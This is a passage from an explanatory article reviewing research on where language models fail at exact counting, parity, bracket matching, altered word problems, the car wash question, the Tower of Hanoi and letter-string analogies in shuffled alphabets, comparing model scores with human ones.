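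The model had judged all 2,046 shorter strings correctly. Only 64 of those balance, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 97%. A high accuracy score would therefore be weak evidence that the model follows the rule, which is a good argument for using the zero-error horizon instead. The horizon's drawback is that a single mistake determines it. When Sato reworded the multiplication question in five ways, the horizon of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 ranged from 26 to 43.

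Sato tried reasoning mode only on the brackets, not on the parity question or the product. On 22 January 2026, through the web interface, GPT-5.2-Thinking often made the same mistake of calling the string balanced. Reasoning therefore did not reliably fix the mistake, but Sato gives no failure rate, so it is unclear how often it helped.

Brackets also make counting harder. In another test from the May study, Dai and Fan gave models a list of records, each with a label and a set of nested brackets, and asked how many labels matched the innermost item. GPT-5.4 succeeded with up to 416 matches. Seven other OpenAI models, including GPT-5.2, failed at the starting length of 32.

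### Why one more symbol is hard to register

A transformer layer collects information from earlier positions by taking weighted averages. If k of the n digits in a string are 1s and a layer weights all the digits equally, the average is k/n. For 11000 that is 2/5, or 0.4, and changing one 0 to a 1 would make it 0.6. In a string of 1,000 digits, 500 ones give 0.500 and 501 give 0.501. The averages for neighbouring counts differ by 1/n, so later layers have to separate closer values as the string grows.

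A row made up entirely of a's has a further problem, because the average over the a's is the same however many there are. The layer needs something else for comparison. If it averages over n a's and one start marker, the marker's share is 1/(n + 1), and one more a changes that share by

$$\frac{1}{n+1}-\frac{1}{n+2}=\frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}$$

This is about 0.0076 at 10 items and 0.0001 at 100. Real models also receive the position of each token, so they are not limited to this method. Still, *Count Me If You Can*, by Bai and Mehrotra, reports similar crowding inside two models of about 30 billion parameters, where the internal states for neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring low counts.

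Parity is harder, because each extra 1 flips the answer but barely changes the average. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that if a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and there is a limit to how sharply each layer can respond to its input, the effect of changing one symbol shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the length of the string. Such a network therefore cannot stay both correct and confident about parity as strings get longer. Hahn also proved that a simpler transformer, in which each attention step selects a single position, cannot compute parity at every length or match brackets of two kinds with any fixed number of layers.

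Sharper components escape this limit. The majority gates described earlier, which let a shallow circuit count, can also decide parity in a few layers. One layer of gates tests whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to n. The next combines the results, each of them 1 for yes and 0 for no, with alternating signs:

$$\text{parity} = [k \ge 1] - [k \ge 2] + [k \ge 3] - \dots$$

With two 1s, as in 11000, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, which means even. So a shallow network can compute whether the number of 1s is even, but it needs a separate, very precise threshold for every possible count, and training has to find them all.

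Writing out steps makes the task much easier in principle. For 11000, a model can write the parity after each digit (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and each entry depends only on the previous entry and the new digit. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that a slightly modified transformer can carry out any computation that needs only a fixed set of states to track what it has read so far, if the number of written steps is proportional to the input length. A model can also write the current depth after each bracket, which helps with bracket checking.

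None of this accounts for the mistake on 11000, though, because in a string of five digits the averages are still 0.2 apart.

### Comparison with people

People also lose exactness when they have no time to count. When a group of dots appears for a fraction of a second, most people give the exact number only up to about four, and estimate beyond that. Hou and colleagues (2025) distinguish this rapid estimation of many objects at once from exact counting, which needs a procedure. Each item gets one number word, the words come in a fixed order, and the last word gives the total.

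A model's direct answer is closer to a person's glance than to counting step by step, because the model processes the whole row in parallel. An exact count of 50 or 100 items is far beyond what people can do at a glance. The comparison somewhat favours the model, since every item stays available to it until it answers, whereas the dots shown to people disappear. But failing to count 200 items without writing out any steps is not evidence that a model lacks an ability people have. A person counting with a pencil is better compared with a model that is allowed to write out its steps.

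Dai and Fan told models to return a single integer and no words, which forbade counting in the visible reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often counted there anyway. In a follow-up test with reasoning off and a limit of 128 tokens per reply, it began to write out its count somewhere between 39 and 65 items, and the limit cut it off. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it reached 320 or more. Writing out the count therefore seems to have let this model count hundreds more items, and its "reasoning off" result was not a silent count. This behaviour appeared in only about 3% of all replies. Claude Opus 4.1 broke the format in only 5% of its replies and still counted to 580.

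The instruction left models free to count in their hidden reasoning. Reasoning brought no median gain across 77 models, although the median pair of runs used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Capacity rose by more than half in seven of the 77 pairs and fell by more than a third in two. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 12 items to at least 70. In 16 pairs the reasoning version ran out of tokens before it reached a clear counting limit, so Dai and Fan repeated those runs with four times the allowance. That raised the median gain across all pairs to one item, although ten of the 16 still had no clear limit. All the reasoning runs used medium effort, and a higher setting might do better.

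Dai and Fan classified 697 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers, and in 434 of them the final number did not follow from the visible working. In about a third of the 697, the model copied out the row or a numbered list and then counted its copy, which drifted from the original, ran on too long or stopped at a round number. One model went on to 1,000 before it called the exercise "a simulation of counting to 1000". Some companies show only a summary of the reasoning, so the traces may leave out steps the model took.

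Dai and Fan attribute the failures to a lack of landmarks. A person counting pebbles can move each one aside, but a model cannot mark its prompt, and writing "57 so far" does not show which a comes next. The same models did much better when the steps had names. Claude Sonnet 5, whose counting capacity was 89 a's, followed a chain of about 300 links from one word to another and kept a running total through 320 additions and subtractions. The explanation is probably incomplete, because Claude Sonnet 5 could also copy a row of up to 448 a's exactly, and so should be able to number them as it copies.

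This is better evidence of a real weakness than the direct answers, since the models had room to use the method a person would and often used it badly. It is less certain how much this weakness matters for other work. Dai and Fan compared counting capacities with estimates of how long a task each model can complete, made by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Across 24 models the two were clearly related (a correlation of 0.74), even after allowing for general ability. But across four Claude Opus releases, METR's estimate rose from 100 to 719 minutes while the counting capacity stayed near 600, so models can get much better at long tasks without being able to count any further.

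Both studies left out tools, which would remove the counting problem here as they do for letters. Sato accepts that a calculator might extend the horizon for multiplication without limit, but notes that a model has to decide to use it and may not do so when the numbers look small. A counting program also needs an exact copy of the row. When Dai and Fan made two models copy rows into a tool call, Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 items exactly but left out 50 to 200 items from longer rows. Claude Sonnet 5 added as many as 475 items to rows longer than 448, so a program counting either model's faulty copy would return the wrong total.

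## Changed word problems and the Tower of Hanoi

Counting a row of a's means applying one known rule repeatedly. A word problem also requires formalisation, because the solver must work out which numbers to add, which to multiply and which to ignore. Changing the names and numbers in a problem should lower a model's accuracy if it depends on wording familiar from its training, but not if it follows the problem's logical form.

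### School problems with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple ran this test in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They started from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school maths questions, and turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times gave them 50 sets of 100 questions. Each prompt included eight worked examples, and the 25 models could write out their steps.

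The researchers also made some questions longer. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs

$$10 \times 0.60 + 50 \times 0.50 = \$31$$

An extra clause cuts the price to $0.30 a minute after the first 25 minutes, which lowers the total to $24. Another takes 25% off any bill above $10, so the caller pays $18.

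Another version added a clause that did not affect the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, since small kiwis still count. Both o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

These are the scores of six of the models, in per cent:

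| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions made little difference to the stronger models' scores, but several small models lost five to eight points. Changing the numbers had a larger effect than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect contamination, because 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than they typically did on the changed ones.

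Even the smaller drops are disputed. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the original 100 questions as exact, which made most of the drops statistically significant. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected in 2025 that the original questions are also a sample, so the scores on them have random error too. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in a later version of their paper that the drops are not significant on that assumption.

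They also found it striking that a model's score varied from one set to the next. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. But if each answer had simply had a 79.1% chance of being right, independently of the others, the standard deviation would have been larger:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.791 \times 0.209}{100}} \approx 0.041, \text{ or } 4.1 \text{ points}$$

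So the spread between sets isn't surprising. The same model got some versions of a question right and others wrong, which is more informative because every version needed the same steps.

The irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy far more, and these drops are much too large to be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many training examples in which similar wording called for a subtraction. Showing them eight solved versions of the same question without the extra clause didn't help the stronger models, though it helped some weaker ones a lot.

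Some of these questions seem unfair, though the kiwi question does not. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation, but the "if" suggests that it matters, and many people would probably take it into account. School problems also rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so a pupil who assumes that every number matters will usually be right.

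### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a much simpler problem. They point out that GPT-4o coped well with the new names and numbers in GSM-Symbolic, so those questions say little against strong models. In their own problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. Her brother's sisters are Alice's M sisters plus Alice herself:

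$$\text{sisters of Alice's brother} = M + 1$$

The number of brothers doesn't matter. With four sisters and one brother, the answer is 5, and with one sister and four brothers, it is 2. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered the one-sister question correctly almost every time and the four-sister question almost never. The researchers asked each question 60 times, and the pattern was the same whether they told the model to think carefully or to give only a number. The two questions have the same logical form, but they also mention the brothers and sisters in a different order, so the numbers may not be the only cause of the difference.

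GPT-4o averaged 59% correct over four versions, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other models got less than 40%, and many never gave a correct answer.

To see which step went wrong, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the same family but asked how many girls there were in total. The answer was again M + 1, and models that had scored close to zero on the original question mostly got this one right. They could add one to M and identify Alice as a girl, so their original error seems to have been in representing the problem, by not counting Alice among her brother's sisters, rather than in calculating the answer.

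The researchers published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June, answered all four versions almost perfectly but did badly on a similar problem that was not yet public. In that problem, Alice has three sisters and her brother Bob has six brothers, and the model must work out how many brothers Alice has (seven). Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained the model on the published problem, though a month is not much time for that. They showed that such training could produce the same pattern by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. The model went from almost no correct answers to almost all correct on most versions, but it still did poorly on the question about Bob.

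Reasoning models did better but were still not reliable. The researchers tested them on a version of the question that replaced brothers and sisters with male and female friends. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, and their accuracy still depended heavily on the numbers in the question. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 94.3% on a set of competition maths problems but 0.3% on the question about friends. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%, and their accuracy varied much less.

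This is stronger evidence than the GSM-Symbolic scores, because the problem is short and unambiguous if one assumes that all the children share both parents, and the control questions rule out several innocent explanations. But it covers only one family of problems. The study appeared in a journal in January 2026, though the newest leading model it tested is o3-mini, from January 2025.

### Should one walk to the car wash?

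A question that spread online in February 2026 tests newer models. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car must be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the question began as a post on Mastodon by a user who had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, all of which recommended walking.

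In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times that month for Opper, a company that sells access to LLMs. Five models correctly answered "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4 and, oddly, the old and small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Thirty-three models were never right, including GPT-5.2, which was newer than GPT-5.

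Some of the explanations were strange. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. In an earlier single trial, Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later trials, it gave the same argument but answered "walk".

Opper also had a polling company put the question to 10,000 people, of whom 71.5% said "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better. The human score is surprisingly low and may mostly reflect people tapping one of two buttons without much thought, but more than a quarter of them still missed an answer that is supposed to be obvious to everyone.

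A correct answer can also mislead, because a model that always recommends driving will pass the test even if it ignores the need to have the car at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two versions of each question. One has a hidden condition, such as the car having to be at the car wash, and the other removes it with a small change, such as having the person go there to buy a gift card. A model that takes the condition into account should change its answer between the two versions.

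They first looked at direct answers from seven open models, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Their measure was the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers at distance d:

$$s(d) = \log P(\text{walk}) - \log P(\text{drive})$$

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. For a trip to a coffee shop, the score should start high and fall as the distance grows. For the car wash it should be negative at every distance, since nobody can wash a car that they left at home. In fact it fell with distance in much the same way as for the coffee shop, only from a lower starting point:

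$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

Here δ is a negative number that differs for each model. The models treated the need for the car as one more reason to drive, which a short enough distance could outweigh. Six of the seven preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, but its score followed the same curve. It only weakly preferred walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so a small change in its score was enough to change its answer.

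Li and colleagues then had human raters judge 141 candidate pairs of everyday questions, and kept the 100 that met their standards for agreement and clarity. They put these to ten models in July 2026, with the models' usual reasoning settings. Each question offered a cautious option that satisfied the possible condition (such as driving) and a convenient one (such as walking). The *selectivity* of a model is

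$$S = p_A - p_R$$

where $p_A$ is how often it picks the cautious option when the condition applies and $p_R$ is how often it does so when the condition is absent. A perfect model has a selectivity of 1. One that always picks the cautious option has a selectivity of 0, despite getting every question right in which the condition applies.

| | Condition applies ($p_A$) | Condition absent ($p_R$) | Selectivity |
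|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

(The selectivities come from unrounded figures.) The best model was about as selective as the raters, but the raters' score is inflated because the researchers had used the same ratings to choose the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but it was too cautious on about one in five questions where no condition applied. Its perfect score in Wunderlich's test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

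Questions like the original car wash one, where an object had to be at the destination, remained the hardest. The ten models answered them correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92 to 100% for questions with other kinds of condition. GPT-5.4 was correct 47% of the time. One question asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and on average the models correctly said "drive" 46% of the time. Training on the famous question evidently hadn't taught them to consider whether an object has to be at the destination.

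Better prompts can get a model to answer the famous question correctly. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials when the prompt contained only a short reasoning framework. When the same framework was part of a long prompt from a commercial product, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one version of the prompt and in six of 20 with another. A prompt that gets a model to answer "drive" may also make it give that answer too often. Li and colleagues tested three general instructions, such as one to list the necessary conditions first, on each of four models. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, and the improvement was slight.

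The failure also occurs in questions that have nothing to do with cars. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,145 requests for a plan or a calculation that include something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and not go along with the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model in Li and colleagues' test, scored 14.4%.

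These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, since Wu and colleagues deliberately kept questions that had defeated a strong model. In 21.7% of its answers, GPT-5.5 recognised the problem but helped anyway, a milder failure than raising no objection at all, which it did in 32.4%. Models failed more often when a request contained more irrelevant numbers, much as irrelevant clauses had misled the models of 2024. The models often answered correctly when the researchers asked about the impossibility separately from the task. Models of mid-2026 therefore often had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it while carrying out the task.

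### The Tower of Hanoi

Word problems are difficult mostly because the model has to find the right rule. In June 2025, Apple researchers, including four who had worked on GSM-Symbolic, tested what happens when the prompt gives the rules and the model only has to follow them. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) used four puzzles, of which the Tower of Hanoi became the best known.

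The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

The largest disc can move only when all the others are out of its way, in a stack on the spare peg. So the player has to move n − 1 discs to the spare peg, move the largest disc once, and then move the n − 1 discs back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n discs, then

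$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1$$

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each one less than a power of two. The pattern continues because doubling $2^{n-1} - 1$ and adding one gives $2^n - 1$. Five discs need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

Shojaee and colleagues asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, for the complete list of moves. A program checked each move, and any legal route to the goal counted as correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs and fell to about zero with more. Claude without reasoning and DeepSeek's ordinary model collapsed at fewer discs, though they did as well as the reasoning models or better on the easiest puzzles.

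Some other results were harder to explain:

- **Less reasoning on harder puzzles.** As the models approached the point of collapse, they wrote fewer reasoning tokens, although most were far below their limit.
- **No benefit from the solution.** When the prompt contained an algorithm for solving the puzzle, the models collapsed at about the same number of discs.
- **Early mistakes.** With ten discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first error. With 12 discs it went wrong before move 50.
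- **Failure on a much shorter puzzle.** In a river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present. Claude failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few worked examples of this puzzle in larger sizes.

They concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

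### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* and blamed the design of the tests. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) One of the objections was plainly right. The river-crossing tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, and models received a zero for not solving them. Shojaee and colleagues later limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and point out that most of the models had already failed at three pairs.

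Lawsen also argued that the lists of moves were too long. At about 10 tokens per move, the final list for n discs takes roughly

$$10 \times (2^n - 1) \text{ tokens}$$

so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 discs. This can explain failures on the very largest towers, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 discs. But it can't explain a collapse at eight discs, where the list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one replication a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That may account for some of the failures, but in Shojaee and colleagues' tests the typical first error with eight discs came at around move 40. Ending a list early and getting a move wrong are different failures.

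For the reply, Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would print the 32,767 moves needed for 15 discs. The models were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They compare it to a student using software in an exam meant to test integration by hand.

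Lawsen's result does not show that the model could have worked out the solution, because a model can reproduce a textbook program from memory. But writing out hundreds of moves without a mistake tests care and patience more than understanding, and most people who understand the puzzle would also rather write the program.

The same choice affects less famous problems. The Computational Complexity blog post *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026) describes a puzzle in which five letters stand for digits and ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20,320. The free version of ChatGPT missed some of the seven solutions, while a paid version found them all by writing a program that tried every combination.

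### How small errors add up

A long list of moves can go wrong even if the model is very reliable at each one. If every move has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, then the chance of getting all T moves right is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^T$$

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes 1,023 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of getting the full solution right is $0.999^{1023} \approx 36\%$. At 99.99%, it would be about 90%.

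| Discs | Moves | All correct at 99.9% per move | All correct at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0% | 4% |

So a sharp fall in accuracy on large towers doesn't by itself show a model has stopped following the rules. Lawsen mentions this argument but doesn't rely on it, because it assumes a model can't detect its limits and change its approach. A model that checks its work could also do better than the formula predicts.

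The formula doesn't fit Apple's results very well, though. A model that is right 97% of the time with five discs should, at the same error rate per move, still be right 77% of the time with eight. The actual models had largely collapsed by then. And if the first error comes at around move 40, the error rate is nearer to one in 40 than one in 1,000. At that rate a model would solve the five-disc puzzle less than half the time:

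$$\left(\tfrac{39}{40}\right)^{31} \approx 0.46$$

The chance of an error on each move must therefore have risen with the number of discs. Random token sampling wasn't the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token, it collapsed at eight discs, slightly earlier than the nine it reached with random sampling.

One possible reason is that the models stopped writing down where the discs were. Lawsen notes that on large towers they usually went straight to the final list of moves instead of recording the position after each one. A person with the real puzzle can look at the pegs, but a model that writes only moves has to work out the current position from its earlier moves. A person reciting the moves with their eyes shut would probably make mistakes too. This would explain why larger towers caused more errors per move, but not why the models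 didn't write down the positions when they had plenty of room.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 were old models by December 2026, and newer ones can follow longer procedures. In Dai and Fan's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 kept a running total over more steps than the eight-disc puzzle takes, though each step was simpler. Changes in wording can still disrupt long tasks, as they did for GPT-5.4 on Jiang and Zhai's longest queues.

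## Letter-string analogies in unfamiliar alphabets

In a letter-string analogy, the solver has to find the rule from a single example. If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? Most people answer ijl, because the last letter of the example moved one place along the alphabet. Fewer people prefer ijd, which also fits the example if the rule is "replace the last letter with d". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s to study analogy in a setting that requires very little other knowledge.

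Various web pages discuss such puzzles, so a model may have seen many of them in training. Researchers therefore changed the alphabet and printed the new order in the prompt:

| Alphabet | Example | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a b c d e f g h i j k l …` | `a b c` → `a b d` | `i j k` → ? | `i j l` |
| `x y l k w b f z t n j r …` | `x y l` → `x y k` | `t n j` → ? | `t n r` |
| `* @ % ! ^ # ~ …` | `* @ %` → `* @ !` | `! ^ #` → ? | `! ^ ~` |

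The rule is the same in all three rows. With the shuffled letters, the solver also has to find the string's last letter in the printed list, read off the letter after it, and ignore the usual order, in which k comes before l. The symbols have no usual order, so the solver can rely only on the list.

Some versions use a longer step, and the solver must also notice its length. If xylk becomes xylb, the last letter has moved two places, from k past w to b, so tnjr becomes tnja.

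### GPT-3 against college students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3, an OpenAI model of that year, with 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The puzzles used the ordinary alphabet and six kinds of change: adding the next letter, moving the last letter forward, moving the first letter back, removing a repeated letter, replacing a letter that was out of place, and sorting. In many puzzles the question also differed from the example in another way, such as every letter being doubled or the order being reversed.

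GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds. If the students had got half the puzzles right, GPT-3 would have got 64%. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same kinds of puzzle (a correlation of 0.7). Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without direct training on such tasks.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that nobody could rule out similar puzzles in GPT-3's training data. They tested GPT-3 and 121 University of Washington students on puzzles that used the table's shuffled alphabet and steps of two places. The students did about as well as on the ordinary puzzles. GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six kinds of change. It did better on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, whose answers use only letters already in the question.

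In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger study with 263 people and three models. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, and in other puzzles they used symbols instead of letters. In the simplest puzzles, where the question differed from the example only in its letters, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3 and 45.2% for GPT-4. People's accuracy was roughly the same across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most steeply with symbols.

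The gap between people and GPT-4 was smaller on harder puzzles. When the question differed from the example in one more way, people averaged 35.8% and GPT-4 27.1%. People also did much worse on these puzzles with symbols than with letters, so they can cope with any alphabet only when the puzzles are fairly simple.

The conditions also favoured people, who had 20 to 30 minutes for 14 puzzles, whereas the models had to answer directly. Lewis and Mitchell chose this format because Webb and colleagues had made their original claim about simple prompts without worked examples, but the results therefore provide little evidence about models that can write out their steps.

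### Was it a counting problem?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that models fail these puzzles because they are bad at counting along a list, which the solver must do to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet. They therefore gave puzzles in Hodel and West's alphabet to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. For comparison, 99 people each did six puzzles with one-place steps, and another 97 each did six with two-place steps.

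GPT-4 got 21.7% right without code, but did about as well as the human participants when it could run code. When the researchers told the code-running version not to use code, it got 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code itself. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning helped a little, but it still did much worse than the participants.

The prompt said nothing about positions or code. In one puzzle, qahv became qahm, and GPT-4 had to change kwbf in the same way. It wrote a short program to look up the positions of the letters in the example, counting from zero:

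$$(12, 13, 14, 15) \rightarrow (12, 13, 14, 17)$$

GPT-4 wrote that only the last number had changed, increasing by two. In the question, f is at position 6, so t, at position 8, replaces it, and the answer is kwbt.

The first version of the reply, which Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) posted a year earlier, lists GPT-4's errors on 120 puzzles with code. Its scores follow from that list:

| Kind of change | Correct, one-place steps | Correct, two-place steps |
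|---|---|---|
| Adding the next letter | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Moving the last letter forward | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Moving the first letter back | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Removing a repeated letter | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Replacing an out-of-place letter | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sorting | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| All | 40 of 60 | 30 of 60 |

Some of the errors behind the low scores in the table follow a valid alternative rule, so they are not clear failures. In one sorting puzzle, xklyw became xylkw, and the task was to change hrqaj in the same way. Sorting it by the shuffled alphabet gives jrqah. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives haqrj. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors followed a valid alternative rule. Lewis and Mitchell had found a similar share, 39%, among people's errors.

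The score of one in ten is harder to attribute to counting alone. In the nine puzzles it got wrong, GPT-4 assumed that the step in the example was one place long and did not run code to check. Webb and colleagues count this as more evidence of trouble with counting. But noticing that a step is two places long is part of finding the rule, so the mistake could equally count as a failure of abstraction.

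### How one weakness can hide behind another

To solve one of these puzzles, a model has to find the rule and then apply it in the new alphabet:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{finds the rule}) \times P(\text{applies it correctly} \mid \text{finds the rule})$$

GPT-4's score of 22% without code can't show that it was bad at abstraction. A model would get the same score if it always found the rule but applied it correctly only 22% of the time, or if it found the rule 22% of the time and always applied it correctly. Webb and colleagues compare the problem to testing young children or animals, who may fail a task because of a side demand unrelated to the ability being tested.

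Their experiment with code partly answers the question. If GPT-4 had found only 22% of the rules, and code had helped only with applying them, its score could not have risen above 22%. But code probably helped it find the rules too, since a two-place step is much easier to see in the numbers 15 and 17 than in the letters v and m. A cleaner test would print each letter's position in the prompt and forbid code.

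Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation because seeing which letter comes after b in the shuffled alphabet doesn't require knowing that b is the sixth letter. They had asked GPT-4 directly for the next letter or symbol in each new alphabet, and it was always right. When asked for the previous one, it was right 97% of the time with letters that had moved and always with symbols.

This answer is good for one-place steps but weaker for two-place steps. It also covers only half of what an analogy needs, since naming the letter after t is a different task from recognising, given t and n, that n is the next letter. Webb and colleagues asked a later version of GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, with distances of at most two places in either direction. It was right only 10.8% of the time, less often than if it had picked one of those distances at random.

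Another of Lewis and Mitchell's results is hard to attribute to counting. They used a puzzle that Webb and colleagues had invented, a three-by-three grid of digits in which the solver fills in a missing entry. With the gap in the bottom right corner, GPT-4 got 81.0% right and people 71.5%. When the gap could be anywhere, GPT-4 fell to 47.7%, while people scored 77.1%. When asked where the gap was, GPT-4 correctly identified all nine positions. A gap at the end may be easier for a model because filling it continues the text, but the pattern in the grid is the same wherever the gap is.

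The two sides also disagree about whether code is a fair aid. Lewis and Mitchell argue that it defeats the purpose of the puzzles, which Hofstadter and Mitchell designed so that arithmetic would play no role. Webb and colleagues reply that people also turn unfamiliar problems into familiar ones when they reason by analogy. Code seems fair for testing whether GPT-4 could find such rules at all, because GPT-4 wrote the programs itself and decided what to look up. But its success with code is much weaker evidence that it handled new alphabets as people do, since it mostly failed without a program and people didn't need one.

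### Children, adults and models

If people needed years of practice with alphabets to solve these puzzles, young children should struggle with new ones. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (April 2026), tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models of 2024. Each person solved five short puzzles in the Latin alphabet, five in the Greek alphabet and five in the symbol alphabet from the first table. Each model took the test about as many times as there were adults, with slightly different puzzles. These are the average scores, in per cent:

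| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

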